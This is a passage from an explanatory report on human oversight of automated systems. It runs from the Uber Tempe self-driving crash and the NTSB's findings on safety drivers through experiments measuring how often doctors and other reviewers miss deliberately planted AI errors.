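Those 73 runs were also poor preparation for a rare, deadly failure, though they would have taught the driver a lot about how well the car usually drove. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. If a failure this dangerous happened once in that many runs, a driver who had completed 73 would have had about one chance in 700 of seeing it.

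Uber could also have anticipated the situation the ADS mishandled. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's training included practice with motorised dummies that did the same. Uber had therefore trained its drivers for a common event that it had not programmed the ADS to account for. According to Streetsblog USA, the company later acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the drivers' task was.

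### Probable cause and automation complacency

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, and it attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

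But the NTSB described Vasquez's distraction in its findings as "a typical effect of automation complacency", and concluded in its analysis that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If her failure was typical, it seems odd to call it the cause and the decision to rely on her only a contributing factor.

The two statements are compatible, because a person's failure can be the most direct cause of a crash and also be common among people in the same position. Assigning blame is outside the agency's remit, and its wording had no bearing on whether prosecutors would charge her. Still, the order doesn't help anyone trying to prevent the next crash. An attentive driver in Vasquez's place would probably have saved Herzberg that night, but the next distracted driver would still have had no backup. If Uber had left Volvo's braking on, Herzberg would probably have lived even with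 Vasquez looking down, and pedestrians would also have been protected from other inattentive safety drivers in the fleet.

The word "typical" is also too strong. Vasquez put her phone in the console before the drive began, and the NTSB describes the 26.5-second look as deliberate. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiments, the researchers assigned the competing tasks. The results help explain why a driver might come to feel that the road needs little attention, but neither they nor the 18 known offenders show that people typically respond by breaking a rule and putting on a television programme.

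"Foreseeable" would have been a better word. Uber could foresee that some safety drivers would watch their phones, even if it didn't expect most of them to, because it had already caught some doing it. An analyst who credits a human as a safety barrier has to include deliberate neglect as well as honest lapses in the miss rate, since both put pedestrians in the same danger. On this reading, Vasquez could be seriously at fault while Uber was also wrong to rely on her alone.

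The NTSB's formal statement of probable cause begins with Vasquez, but its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain", and ISHN described Uber's safety culture as the main culprit. In a concurring statement, vice chairman Bruce Landsberg attributed Vasquez's behaviour to complacency after 73 successful trips. He also accused Uber of complacency, arguing that it had removed the second person partly because the tests were going so well. Uber's stated reasons were the new tablet and the chance to run more cars, so this is partly Landsberg's inference. But a long run of uneventful tests could easily have made the decision feel safe to Uber's managers, who saw even less of what happened on the road than the driver did.

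## Safety drivers in road testing since Tempe

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its self-driving headquarters in Pittsburgh.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum testing speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Driving time | Up to 10 hours, with a break required after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break required after 2 |
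| Attention checks | Managers occasionally watched recordings, usually after a report | A camera system sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and reports it to a supervisor |
| Automatic braking | Volvo's system off; Uber's suppressed for one second in some emergencies | Volvo's system on; Uber's brakes without the pause, even if it can only soften the impact |

The second person still recorded events, but now also had to watch the road as a backup. Uber gave the pair at least three weeks of training, which included how to communicate with each other, and recertified them every year. Any employee could ask the company to suspend testing over a safety concern. The teams responsible for training and operational safety moved to a new safety department, separate from the people developing and testing the car.

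The lower speed helps even when nobody is paying attention. At full braking, the SUV would need about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph but only about 23 feet from 25 mph. The speed limit may also have made it easier for Uber to stop suppressing the brakes. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at up to 25 mph, but that may not hold at 45 mph.

The new camera system gave supervisors the kind of information they had lacked about Vasquez. Her final look down lasted about five seconds, so a chime after "several seconds" might have come too late. But a report of her much longer look down on the previous lap would have given a supervisor a reason to call her. The system can't detect when a driver faces the road while thinking about something else. The NTSB concluded only that the second person and the live monitoring begin to address Uber's poor oversight.

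### The fate of the NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, urged other developers to adopt formal safety management before they had a fatal crash of their own, according to Transport Topics. In December 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent recommendations to Uber, two governments and an association of state officials. One recipient was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards.

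| Recipient | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require developers to submit a safety self-assessment if they test on public roads | NHTSA declined in 2020; the NTSB rated its response unacceptable |
| NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including how developers monitor safety drivers | Same |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers | No closing date listed |
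| Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | No closing date listed |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both Arizona measures | Closed in December 2020 as acceptable |
| Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed in April 2024, after another developer had bought the self-driving unit |

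In its reply, NHTSA (2020) argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information. It called voluntary disclosure the best and quickest way to achieve transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider when there was more consensus. This is a reasonable objection to setting a pass mark for self-driving software, which nobody knew how to test well, but a weak one to asking how many people sit in a test car, how long they work and whether anyone checks that they watch the road. NHTSA could have judged those answers without knowing how safe the software was.

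By the time the NTSB finished its investigation, only 16 companies had voluntarily submitted a report, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB (2023) later accused NHTSA of failing to provide the safeguards that road testing needs.

The closed recommendation to the state officials' association only required it to inform and encourage the states, so the association could meet it even if no state changed its rules. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, as it stood in August 2026, still reports that many states lack requirements for managing the risks of testing and that no federal requirements exist.

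### Written rules for test drivers

Most of the detailed guidance on safety drivers is voluntary. In 2015, the engineering society SAE International issued J3018, its guidelines for testing prototypes on public roads. According to the NTSB, that edition covered training and overseeing the safety driver, choosing routes, moving gradually to more complex roads and deciding when the automated system should disengage. This guidance was available to Uber three years before the crash. SAE revised the document in 2020.

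In late 2019, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group affiliated with SAE, published a best practice for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. Britain's national standards body published PAS 1884, a guide to safety operators in automated vehicle trials, in 2021. Both documents are voluntary, although a regulator could make compliance a condition of a permit.

State rules can be binding, but they differ greatly. The table compares state conditions for testing with a person aboard, as the NTSB described them in 2019.

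| | California | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Permit required by law | Permit voluntary, though all six companies testing there had one |
| Training | Specialised training | A plan covering driving, hazard detection and how the automated system works |
| Crew | An operator in the vehicle | Above 25 mph, either two people or one with enhanced training |
| Attention | Operator must drive or actively monitor the vehicle | The same, plus measures against fatigue and inattention |
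| Incidents | Report crashes, and disengagements once a year | Describe safety measures for disengagements |

Pennsylvania's officials told investigators that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced their guidance, and at the time every company testing there used two people in each vehicle. Arizona had not tightened its rules since the crash, so another developer could have tested there exactly as Uber had. The NTSB mentions no limit on shift length in either state.

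California's motor vehicle department proposed a broad revision of its regulations in 2025, so the 2019 conditions may not apply to a company applying now. Those conditions were stricter about having a person in the car than about showing that the person was effective. An operator had to "actively monitor", but a company could satisfy the other conditions in the table without measuring how often its operators looked away.

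### How a better car can be more dangerous for a time

Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk proposed a way to argue that road testing is safe in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They want a developer to show that the driver is alert enough to respond in time, that the response is good enough to deal with the failure, and that the car fails in ways a human can realistically handle. The driver and the car form one system, and its risk depends on both:

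rate of uncorrected failures = rate of dangerous failures by the car × driver's miss rate

The miss rate here includes failures that the driver notices but handles badly or too late. If it stayed constant, every improvement to the car would make testing safer, but it may rise as failures become rarer. The following invented numbers illustrate what could happen as a car improves.

| Dangerous failures by the car | Failures per 100,000 miles | Driver's miss rate | Uncorrected failures per 100,000 miles |
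|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 miles | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| One in 1,000 miles | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| One in 10,000 miles | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| One in 100,000 miles | 1 | 40% | 0.4 |

Between the first and second rows, the car becomes ten times more reliable, but testing becomes twice as dangerous because the driver's miss rate rises twentyfold. Risk rises whenever the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. The miss rate can't exceed 100%, so risk can't keep rising indefinitely as the car improves. In the last row, even a sleeping driver would let through only one failure per 100,000 miles, the same rate as in the first row.

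The peak isn't inevitable either. If the miss rate rose only from 0.1% to 0.5% between the first two rows, uncorrected failures would fall from 1 to 0.5. Laboratory research on monitoring suggests that the miss rate rises, but it can't establish how steeply it rises for professional drivers in real traffic.

Developers also tend to drive more as their cars improve. If a company drives 100,000 miles at the first stage and a million at the second, it should expect one uncorrected failure in the first and 20 in the second. Most of these failures would probably harm no one, because nobody would be in the way, but the public would be exposed to many more of them.

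The argument implies that developers should strengthen supervision as the car improves, or at least avoid weakening it. Uber weakened it by removing the second person a few months before the crash. If a company could keep drivers attentive through long periods when the car seems not to need them, and so hold the miss rate in the third row at 2%, there would be 0.2 uncorrected failures per 100,000 miles instead of 1.

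### Safety drivers' accounts of the job

The best evidence on how safety drivers experience these pressures comes from China. For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers from eight companies between March and July 2022. Most had previously worked as taxi, truck or ride-hailing drivers.

The drivers' initial training lasted from a few weeks to several months and could be demanding. One driver had to pass three exams and said about half of his group failed. But companies taught drivers little about how the technology worked and paid less attention to their understanding after the first months, even though each software update can change how the car fails. Drivers said engineers gave them only a rough idea of what a new version would do, so they had to discover its weaknesses in traffic. One nearly hit an obstacle after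 a remote engineer told him a fault had been fixed.

Employers also gave conflicting instructions about when to take over. Some told drivers to intervene as soon as anything felt wrong. Others wanted them to wait, because an early intervention prevents engineers from learning what the car would have done. Waiting is less safe because it leaves the driver less time to act. If a driver has three seconds to respond to a failure and watches the car's reaction for one, only two remain. One driver admitted that he occasionally waited out of curiosity when no other cars were around.

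Drivers said they ignored these instructions in emergencies and followed their instincts. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be correct. This probably lowers the miss rate, but some of these takeovers will replace a good manoeuvre with a worse one, the driving equivalent of a harmful override.

The interviews seem to contradict the laboratory research on attention. Twenty-four drivers said that supervising the car required much more attention than driving it themselves, and few reported that their attention declined over time. These accounts are plausible because the drivers worked on busy city streets, usually for no more than an hour at a time, and supervised cars that made frequent mistakes. In Koopman and Osyk's terms, they may have been at an early stage, when the car itself keeps the driver alert.

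But people are poor judges of their own lapses, and these drivers could lose their jobs for admitting them. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have held back criticism because the work is sensitive. They recruited volunteers partly through personal contacts, so careless drivers may also have been less likely to take part. The interviews are much stronger evidence about what companies ask of drivers than about how many failures drivers miss.

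Two-thirds of the participants thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly. Chinese traffic law held them responsible as the driver even when the car alone caused a violation. An employer might compensate them for the fine, but it couldn't restore the licence points they needed for any other driving job. One driver said he had no safe choice in a crash, because taking over might mean he had contributed to it, and not taking over meant he had failed to do his job.

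The researchers accept that a strict policy can make drivers more careful. But such a policy also gives drivers a reason not to report near misses, the events a company most needs to hear about if it wants to know its miss rate.

### Monitors in robotaxis and trucks

By 2025, some companies had moved the human out of the driver's seat. When Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat. From there, the employee can watch the road and may be able to make the car stop, but can't steer or brake in the normal way. Tesla later put the employee in the driver's seat for trips that included highways.

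In 2017 an automated shuttle in Las Vegas had a minor collision on its first day of carrying passengers. The attendant was paying attention, but the shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals, and the NTSB found that its design didn't give the attendant sufficient means to take control. An analyst who counts a passenger-seat monitor as a safety barrier therefore has to include only the failures that the monitor's controls can fix in time. A stop button may be enough when the car is creeping towards an obstacle, but it doesn't help when the car needs to swerve or is about to stop in front of a truck.

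Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit, began hauling freight in Texas in May 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it moved an observer from the back of the cab into that seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, which was concerned about prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora said its system remained responsible for all the driving.

If so, Aurora's safety case should give the observer no credit for reducing risk, and it should hold up even if the observer falls asleep. That is a much safer position than Uber's in 2018, provided that Aurora has shown that the truck is safe without the observer. Anyone who counts the observer as an extra precaution still has to ask whether the observer will be paying attention and have enough time to respond.

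Trucks raise a further problem because highways are more monotonous than the city streets where the Chinese drivers worked. In 2023 the federal truck safety regulator held that partly automated trucks needed no special rules, since a licensed driver would be at the wheel. The NTSB objected that this assumed drivers would be unaffected by automation complacency, contrary to the research and its own investigations. It also questioned whether working-hour limits written for people who drive would suit people who monitor. Uber's two-hour limit before a break suggests they might not, but the NTSB did not propose a specific limit.

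Other companies run cars with nobody aboard and rely on remote staff. A remote monitor watches the vehicle's status continuously, as California required in 2019 for tests without a driver. A remote assistant usually steps in only when the car sends a request for help, for example when a parked van blocks its lane. This role is closer to approving an AI agent's actions than to being a safety driver. Its great weakness as a barrier is that the car must first detect that it needs help. The Tempe car identified the emergency far too late for a remote assistant to help.

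### What public data can show

Crash reports are the most obvious evidence on whether the newer practices work. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, including those with a human aboard. Tesla, for example, reported several crashes in its first months in Austin while monitors were in the cars. But companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the written account of a crash as confidential. Without that account, a reader often can't tell whether the monitor missed an error by the car or another driver hit the car while it was stopped.

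Disengagement reports record occasions when the human or the system ended automated driving, so they are closer to a count of problems caught than of problems missed. The count also depends on company policy, since a company that tells its drivers to wait will report fewer disengagements than one that tells them to intervene early, even if the cars are identical. The NTSB cites Koopman and Osyk's criticism that mandatory reporting can make this worse, because a developer can reduce its count by letting the car continue closer to the limits of safety.

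Combining the two sources doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a car has 100 dangerous failures, and the driver corrects 90 and misses ten. Nine of the missed failures do no harm because the road happens to be clear, and one causes a crash. The public sees 90 disengagements and one crash, which suggests a miss rate of one in 91, or about 1%, when the true rate is 10%. In practice the estimate would be even less reliable, because the disengagements would include needless takeovers.

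The company has a better chance of finding the other nine. It can search its driving logs for dangerous errors that nobody corrected, and a camera system like Uber's can show how often its drivers looked away. Outsiders can learn from a company's published rules that it uses two people and limits their hours. But crash and disengagement reports don't contain the figures outsiders need to tell whether those people catch more failures than Uber could have expected Vasquez to catch.

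## Do reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss errors by choosing which of a system's recommendations will be wrong, mixing them with correct ones, and counting how many of the wrong ones people accept. Outsiders can't easily measure a safety driver's miss rate, because they don't know how many mistakes the car made. Most of the experiments below involve doctors, and the doctors usually miss far more than one error in ten, the rate engineers allow for an operator who answers an alarm.

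### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were supervised junior doctors and 11 were experienced physicians. An AI gave a recommendation on each of 40 recordings. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that accuracy fell from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the participants saw the recommendation before answering. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

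The participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All ten recommendations in the last block were wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every incorrect answer matched the AI's, and the miss rate was about 42%. An analyst who had given these reviewers a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 would have expected one of the ten errors to get through. About four did, compared with the five expected from random guessing.

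Some of those misses are ordinary diagnostic errors. Suppose, for illustration, that participants would have classified 75% of the recordings correctly without help. Then 25 of every 100 wrong recommendations would match a mistake they would have made anyway, and the AI would have caused only the other 17 misses. The distinction matters for measuring how strongly the AI sways people, but for a safety analyst the reviewer has failed as a barrier in all 42 cases, because the patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way.

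But the AI caused some of the misses. The participants who answered first were more accurate before they saw the recommendations than afterwards, so some of them changed correct answers to wrong ones. Their unaided accuracy didn't change significantly over the four blocks, which makes it unlikely that they were just getting tired or that the last recordings were harder.

In the first block, participants had the opposite problem and rejected correct recommendations. The AI was right about nine of the ten recordings, but participants averaged only 8.1 correct answers with its help. They rejected nearly 10% of its correct recommendations if they all missed its single error, and about 21% if they all caught it. If a system is wrong only 1% of the time, reviewers who reject 10% of its correct recommendations would introduce almost ten times as many errors as they could fix, even if they caught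 every mistake. Reviewers at work might do much less damage because they can leave an output alone when they are unsure, whereas these participants had to classify every recording.

Few participants noticed any change. Afterwards, 12.5% mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants who answered first also became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% may have made people doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

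The 42% figure isn't a reliable estimate of cardiologists' miss rate, because many of the participants were inexperienced, and they had no patient to examine and no other test results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording. They meant the mismatch as an extra clue that the system had broken down, but because of it, we can't tell how much of the result comes from the AI's errors alone.

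### Doctors trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors trained in AI catch wrong recommendations. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations on three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes these errors as subtle but detectable by a trained doctor.

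Physicians who received sound advice on all six cases named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases. Those who received flawed advice on three of the six did so in 76.1%. If they did as well as the first group on the three cases with sound advice, they were right on only about 62% of the flawed ones, a miss rate of about 38%. With the trial's adjusted gap of 18.3 percentage points across all six cases, the miss rate would be nearer 46%.

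The rate may be even higher among doctors who read the flawed advice. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician; those who didn't could not be misled by its errors. The participants who consulted ChatGPT also used it as an adviser, and a reviewer whose only job is to check a finished output might behave differently.

Zwaan and colleagues objected that bad information would have lowered the doctors' scores whatever its source. This is a good objection to the trial's claim that automation bias explains the result, because no group received the same errors from a human colleague. But it doesn't support counting the doctors as a safety barrier, because if they would also have believed a colleague's mistakes, they are poor at catching mistakes in general.

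Other experiments have compared machine advice with human advice. In a study of public-sector decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found little general tendency to follow an algorithm more than a human expert who gave the same advice. They did find "selective adherence", in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how often cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public changed their answers after receiving advice. The public did so more often, but whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst made no significant difference to them. However, people were consistently least willing to switch when the adviser was a human with low confidence, which the paper interprets as a sign of some bias towards automation.

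So people may not defer to machines much more than they defer to each other. Selective adherence would still be a serious problem for an analyst, because an average miss rate can hide it. Suppose two groups are the same size and are subject to the same number of errors. If reviewers miss 5% of the errors about one group and 15% about the other, they miss 10% overall. The barrier would look acceptable in the log, although people in the second group would be three times as likely to be harmed by an uncorrected error.

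### Doctors who could see the results

Reviewers might learn to distrust a bad system if they saw what happened to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 105 and 118 participants, that gave physicians this chance. Each physician decided whether to give an experimental drug to 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

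| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of effectiveness (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

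When the drug worked, the physicians withheld it from 44% of the patients with the less favourable label, who would have benefited as much as the others. When the drug had no effect, they still rated it moderately effective or better. These results don't give a miss rate, because the physicians weren't accepting or rejecting one recommendation at a time, but they show how a wrong label can keep influencing physicians who have seen evidence against it.

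Part of the reason may be that the label determined which evidence the physicians saw. In the first experiment they treated nearly 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about three untreated patients for comparison. They could see that most treated patients recovered, but had little chance to learn that few would have recovered without the drug. They left about 13 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly right. But scarce evidence can't explain the second experiment, where the physicians left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, saw most of them recover, and still gave the drug an average rating of 47.

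Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the label could have been sensible. The disease and the drug were invented, so the physicians had no medical knowledge to check the AI against, and doctors are normally right to follow an established classification. The physicians also probably assumed that somebody had validated this one. This is a fair defence of their early decisions, but a weaker defence of the ratings they gave after watching 60 patients.

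### Earlier experiments and the effect of experience

In 2019 Green and Chen studied how people use risk scores to predict what defendants will do if released before trial. People who saw the scores predicted better than people who didn't, but worse than the scores alone. The scores also influenced predictions about Black and white defendants differently. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so professionals might do better.

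Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a rating they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the 11 inexperienced readers averaged five months' experience with mammograms, the 11 moderately experienced readers 13 months, and the five very experienced readers nearly 11 years.

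According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, when the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced readers chose the correct category for only 19.8% of mammograms and the very experienced for 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. Five professional societies cited the study in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* when they questioned the premise that readers and AI will catch each other's errors.

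The mammography experiment can't show how many of these mistakes the AI caused, because the radiologists saw a suggestion during every assessment. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless features as aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in an artery. Of the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

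The table gives the results of these experiments as miss rates. For the mammograms and brain scans, it counts every wrong answer as a miss, even one that differs from the AI's. Some researchers use a narrower definition. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, for example, counts a response as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. That is right for studying bias, but a reviewer who replaces one wrong category with another hasn't corrected the error.

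| Reviewers | Miss rate when the AI was wrong | Wrong answers in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians and students, heart sounds (last block) | 42% | Below 42% without the AI |
| AI-trained physicians, written cases | About 38% (estimate) | 9.5% with sound advice |
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 80% | 20% with correct suggestions |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 75% | 19% with correct suggestions |
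| Mammograms, very experienced | 55% | 18% with correct suggestions |
| Brain scans, inexperienced | 77% | 37% without the AI |
| Brain scans, moderately experienced | 53% | 40% without the AI |
| Brain scans, very experienced | 37% | 37% without the AI |

No group comes close to 10%. The AI's false marks did not change how often the very experienced brain-scan readers called a scan unremarkable, yet even they wouldn't qualify for a PFD of 0.1. Reviewers who resist a machine's influence can still fail often if the task itself is hard. Each of those three groups had only 30 readings, so the percentages are rough.

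### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence for human reviewers comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, whose child-welfare screening tool appears in Green's survey. From August 2016, the tool scored each family's risk from 1 to 20 for hotline staff. The county later discovered that a glitch had fed the tool some wrong data, often zeros in place of a family's history, so some scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether the workers had followed the incorrect scores.

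The workers were good at recognising scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. The investigators' findings support these decisions. More than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score in that range went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest.

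The tool also labelled the riskiest cases "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. When the glitch hid this label from a family that should have had it, workers investigated at about the same rate as when the label was there, even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. The tool's errors in understating risk seem to have caused almost no additional misses.

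The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. A family can need an investigation without belonging in the highest-risk group, and the county investigated about 45% of calls overall, so 57% is not a miss rate. But the nine-percentage-point difference suggests that workers only sometimes recognised these errors, or only sometimes thought it worth asking a supervisor.

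De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers resisted the glitch's wrong scores largely because they could still hear the caller's allegations and look up the family's records. If the tool counted a parent's past cases as zero, the worker could see the real number in the database. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether workers catch errors when the data are right but the model's prediction is wrong. It also doesn't show that staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

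### When a human and an AI beat either alone

An organisation also needs to know whether its decisions are better with a reviewer than without one. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

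Humans and AI together did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23). When the humans were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding humans made its results worse (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others in which participants received the same kind of equally accurate AI advice on different tasks.

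| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird task, the AI alone was wrong 27% of the time, and people working with it were wrong 10% of the time. People therefore corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors and missed at most 37%. The miss rate would be lower if some of the remaining mistakes came from people overriding correct AI answers. In the hotel review task, people overrode more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues explain the difference by saying that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

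This supports Bainbridge's doubt about asking people to check a computer that a company bought because it outperforms them. Going by the average result, involving people would make the decisions less accurate. It might still make the decisions safer if the errors people fix are much worse than the ones they introduce.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments make people look worse than they are. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. With feedback, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it they tended to do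 worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations with feedback were associated with a tentative gain of 0.30, and explanations without feedback with a clear loss of 0.31. This makes sense, because people can't learn which explanations to believe unless they sometimes find out that one was wrong. But none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. It is also unclear whether the finding is reassuring about existing reviewers, since many never learn which of their decisions were mistaken.

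### Why some reviewers do better

Allegheny's call workers and the participants in the heart-sound experiment differed most in the information they had. The call workers could consult a source that the glitch had not affected, which gave them the independence that engineers require of a barrier. The participants had only the recording, which many found hard to interpret, and the AI's opinion of it.

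A fault also has to be visible to the person looking for it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. A reviewer who opens the file can easily spot a missing criminal record, but may find no sign of error when a model has weighed accurate information badly. Even an obvious sign may not help reviewers who don't know what it means. In the last block of Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, mismatched sounds and displays were supposed to alert participants that the system had deteriorated, but most never reported it.

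Reviewers need to outperform the system only on the cases it gets wrong, a distinction the meta-analysis can't show. A call worker might predict children's futures less accurately than the tool on average but still know that a particular family has a history the tool missed. Vaccaro and colleagues would prefer to assign people and the system the parts of the work each does better, but only three of the experiments they found had tried this.

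A warning that a system makes errors isn't enough for reviewers to identify which outputs are wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the AI was unreliable.

The remaining difference is that call workers had time to inspect the records, which is the easiest advantage for an employer to take away. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, lists time pressure among the conditions that make clinicians more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. But time alone isn't enough. Qazi and colleagues gave their physicians an average of 12.5 minutes per case, longer than many real reviewers get, and the physicians still missed a large share of the errors.

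The order in which people see the evidence may also matter, but the results conflict. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that clinicians who saw an AI's answer before forming their own deferred to it more. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, participants who saw the AI's answer first got 65% correct, against 52% for the others.

### What planted errors cannot show about practice

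Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to measure how often reviewers miss them. The AI was wrong on 30% of the mammograms in the main set, on half of the cases with flawed advice in Qazi and colleagues' trial, and on half of the heart sounds overall. A hospital would be unlikely to keep using a system with error rates this high. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the laboratory studies could underestimate the share that reviewers miss in practice.

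The mix of cases can also be unrealistic. In ordinary breast cancer screening, almost all the women don't have cancer. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a set in which half the mammograms came from women with cancer, to study how such a high share affects radiologists.

Other features of the experiments could make the figures too high. Nobody's health depended on the answers, and in practice a doctor who suspects a mistake can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. The researchers also chose the errors, so reviewers of a real system will do better than the participants did if its errors are cruder, and worse if they are more plausible.

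Some of these influences raise the miss rate and others lower it, and nobody has measured by how much, so an analyst can't apply a standard correction to a laboratory miss rate and enter the result in a hazard log. Dismissing the experiments and going back to 0.1 would be just as wrong. A range of 37% to 80% among people trained for the task is a good reason to assume that a reviewer misses a substantial share of errors, unless the organisation has evidence from its own cases.

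Such evidence rarely becomes public. The Allegheny evidence exists because a glitch created errors that researchers could later identify, and because the county let them publish their findings. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that such technical faults are common but that openness about them is unusual.

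## How workload and targets turn review into approval

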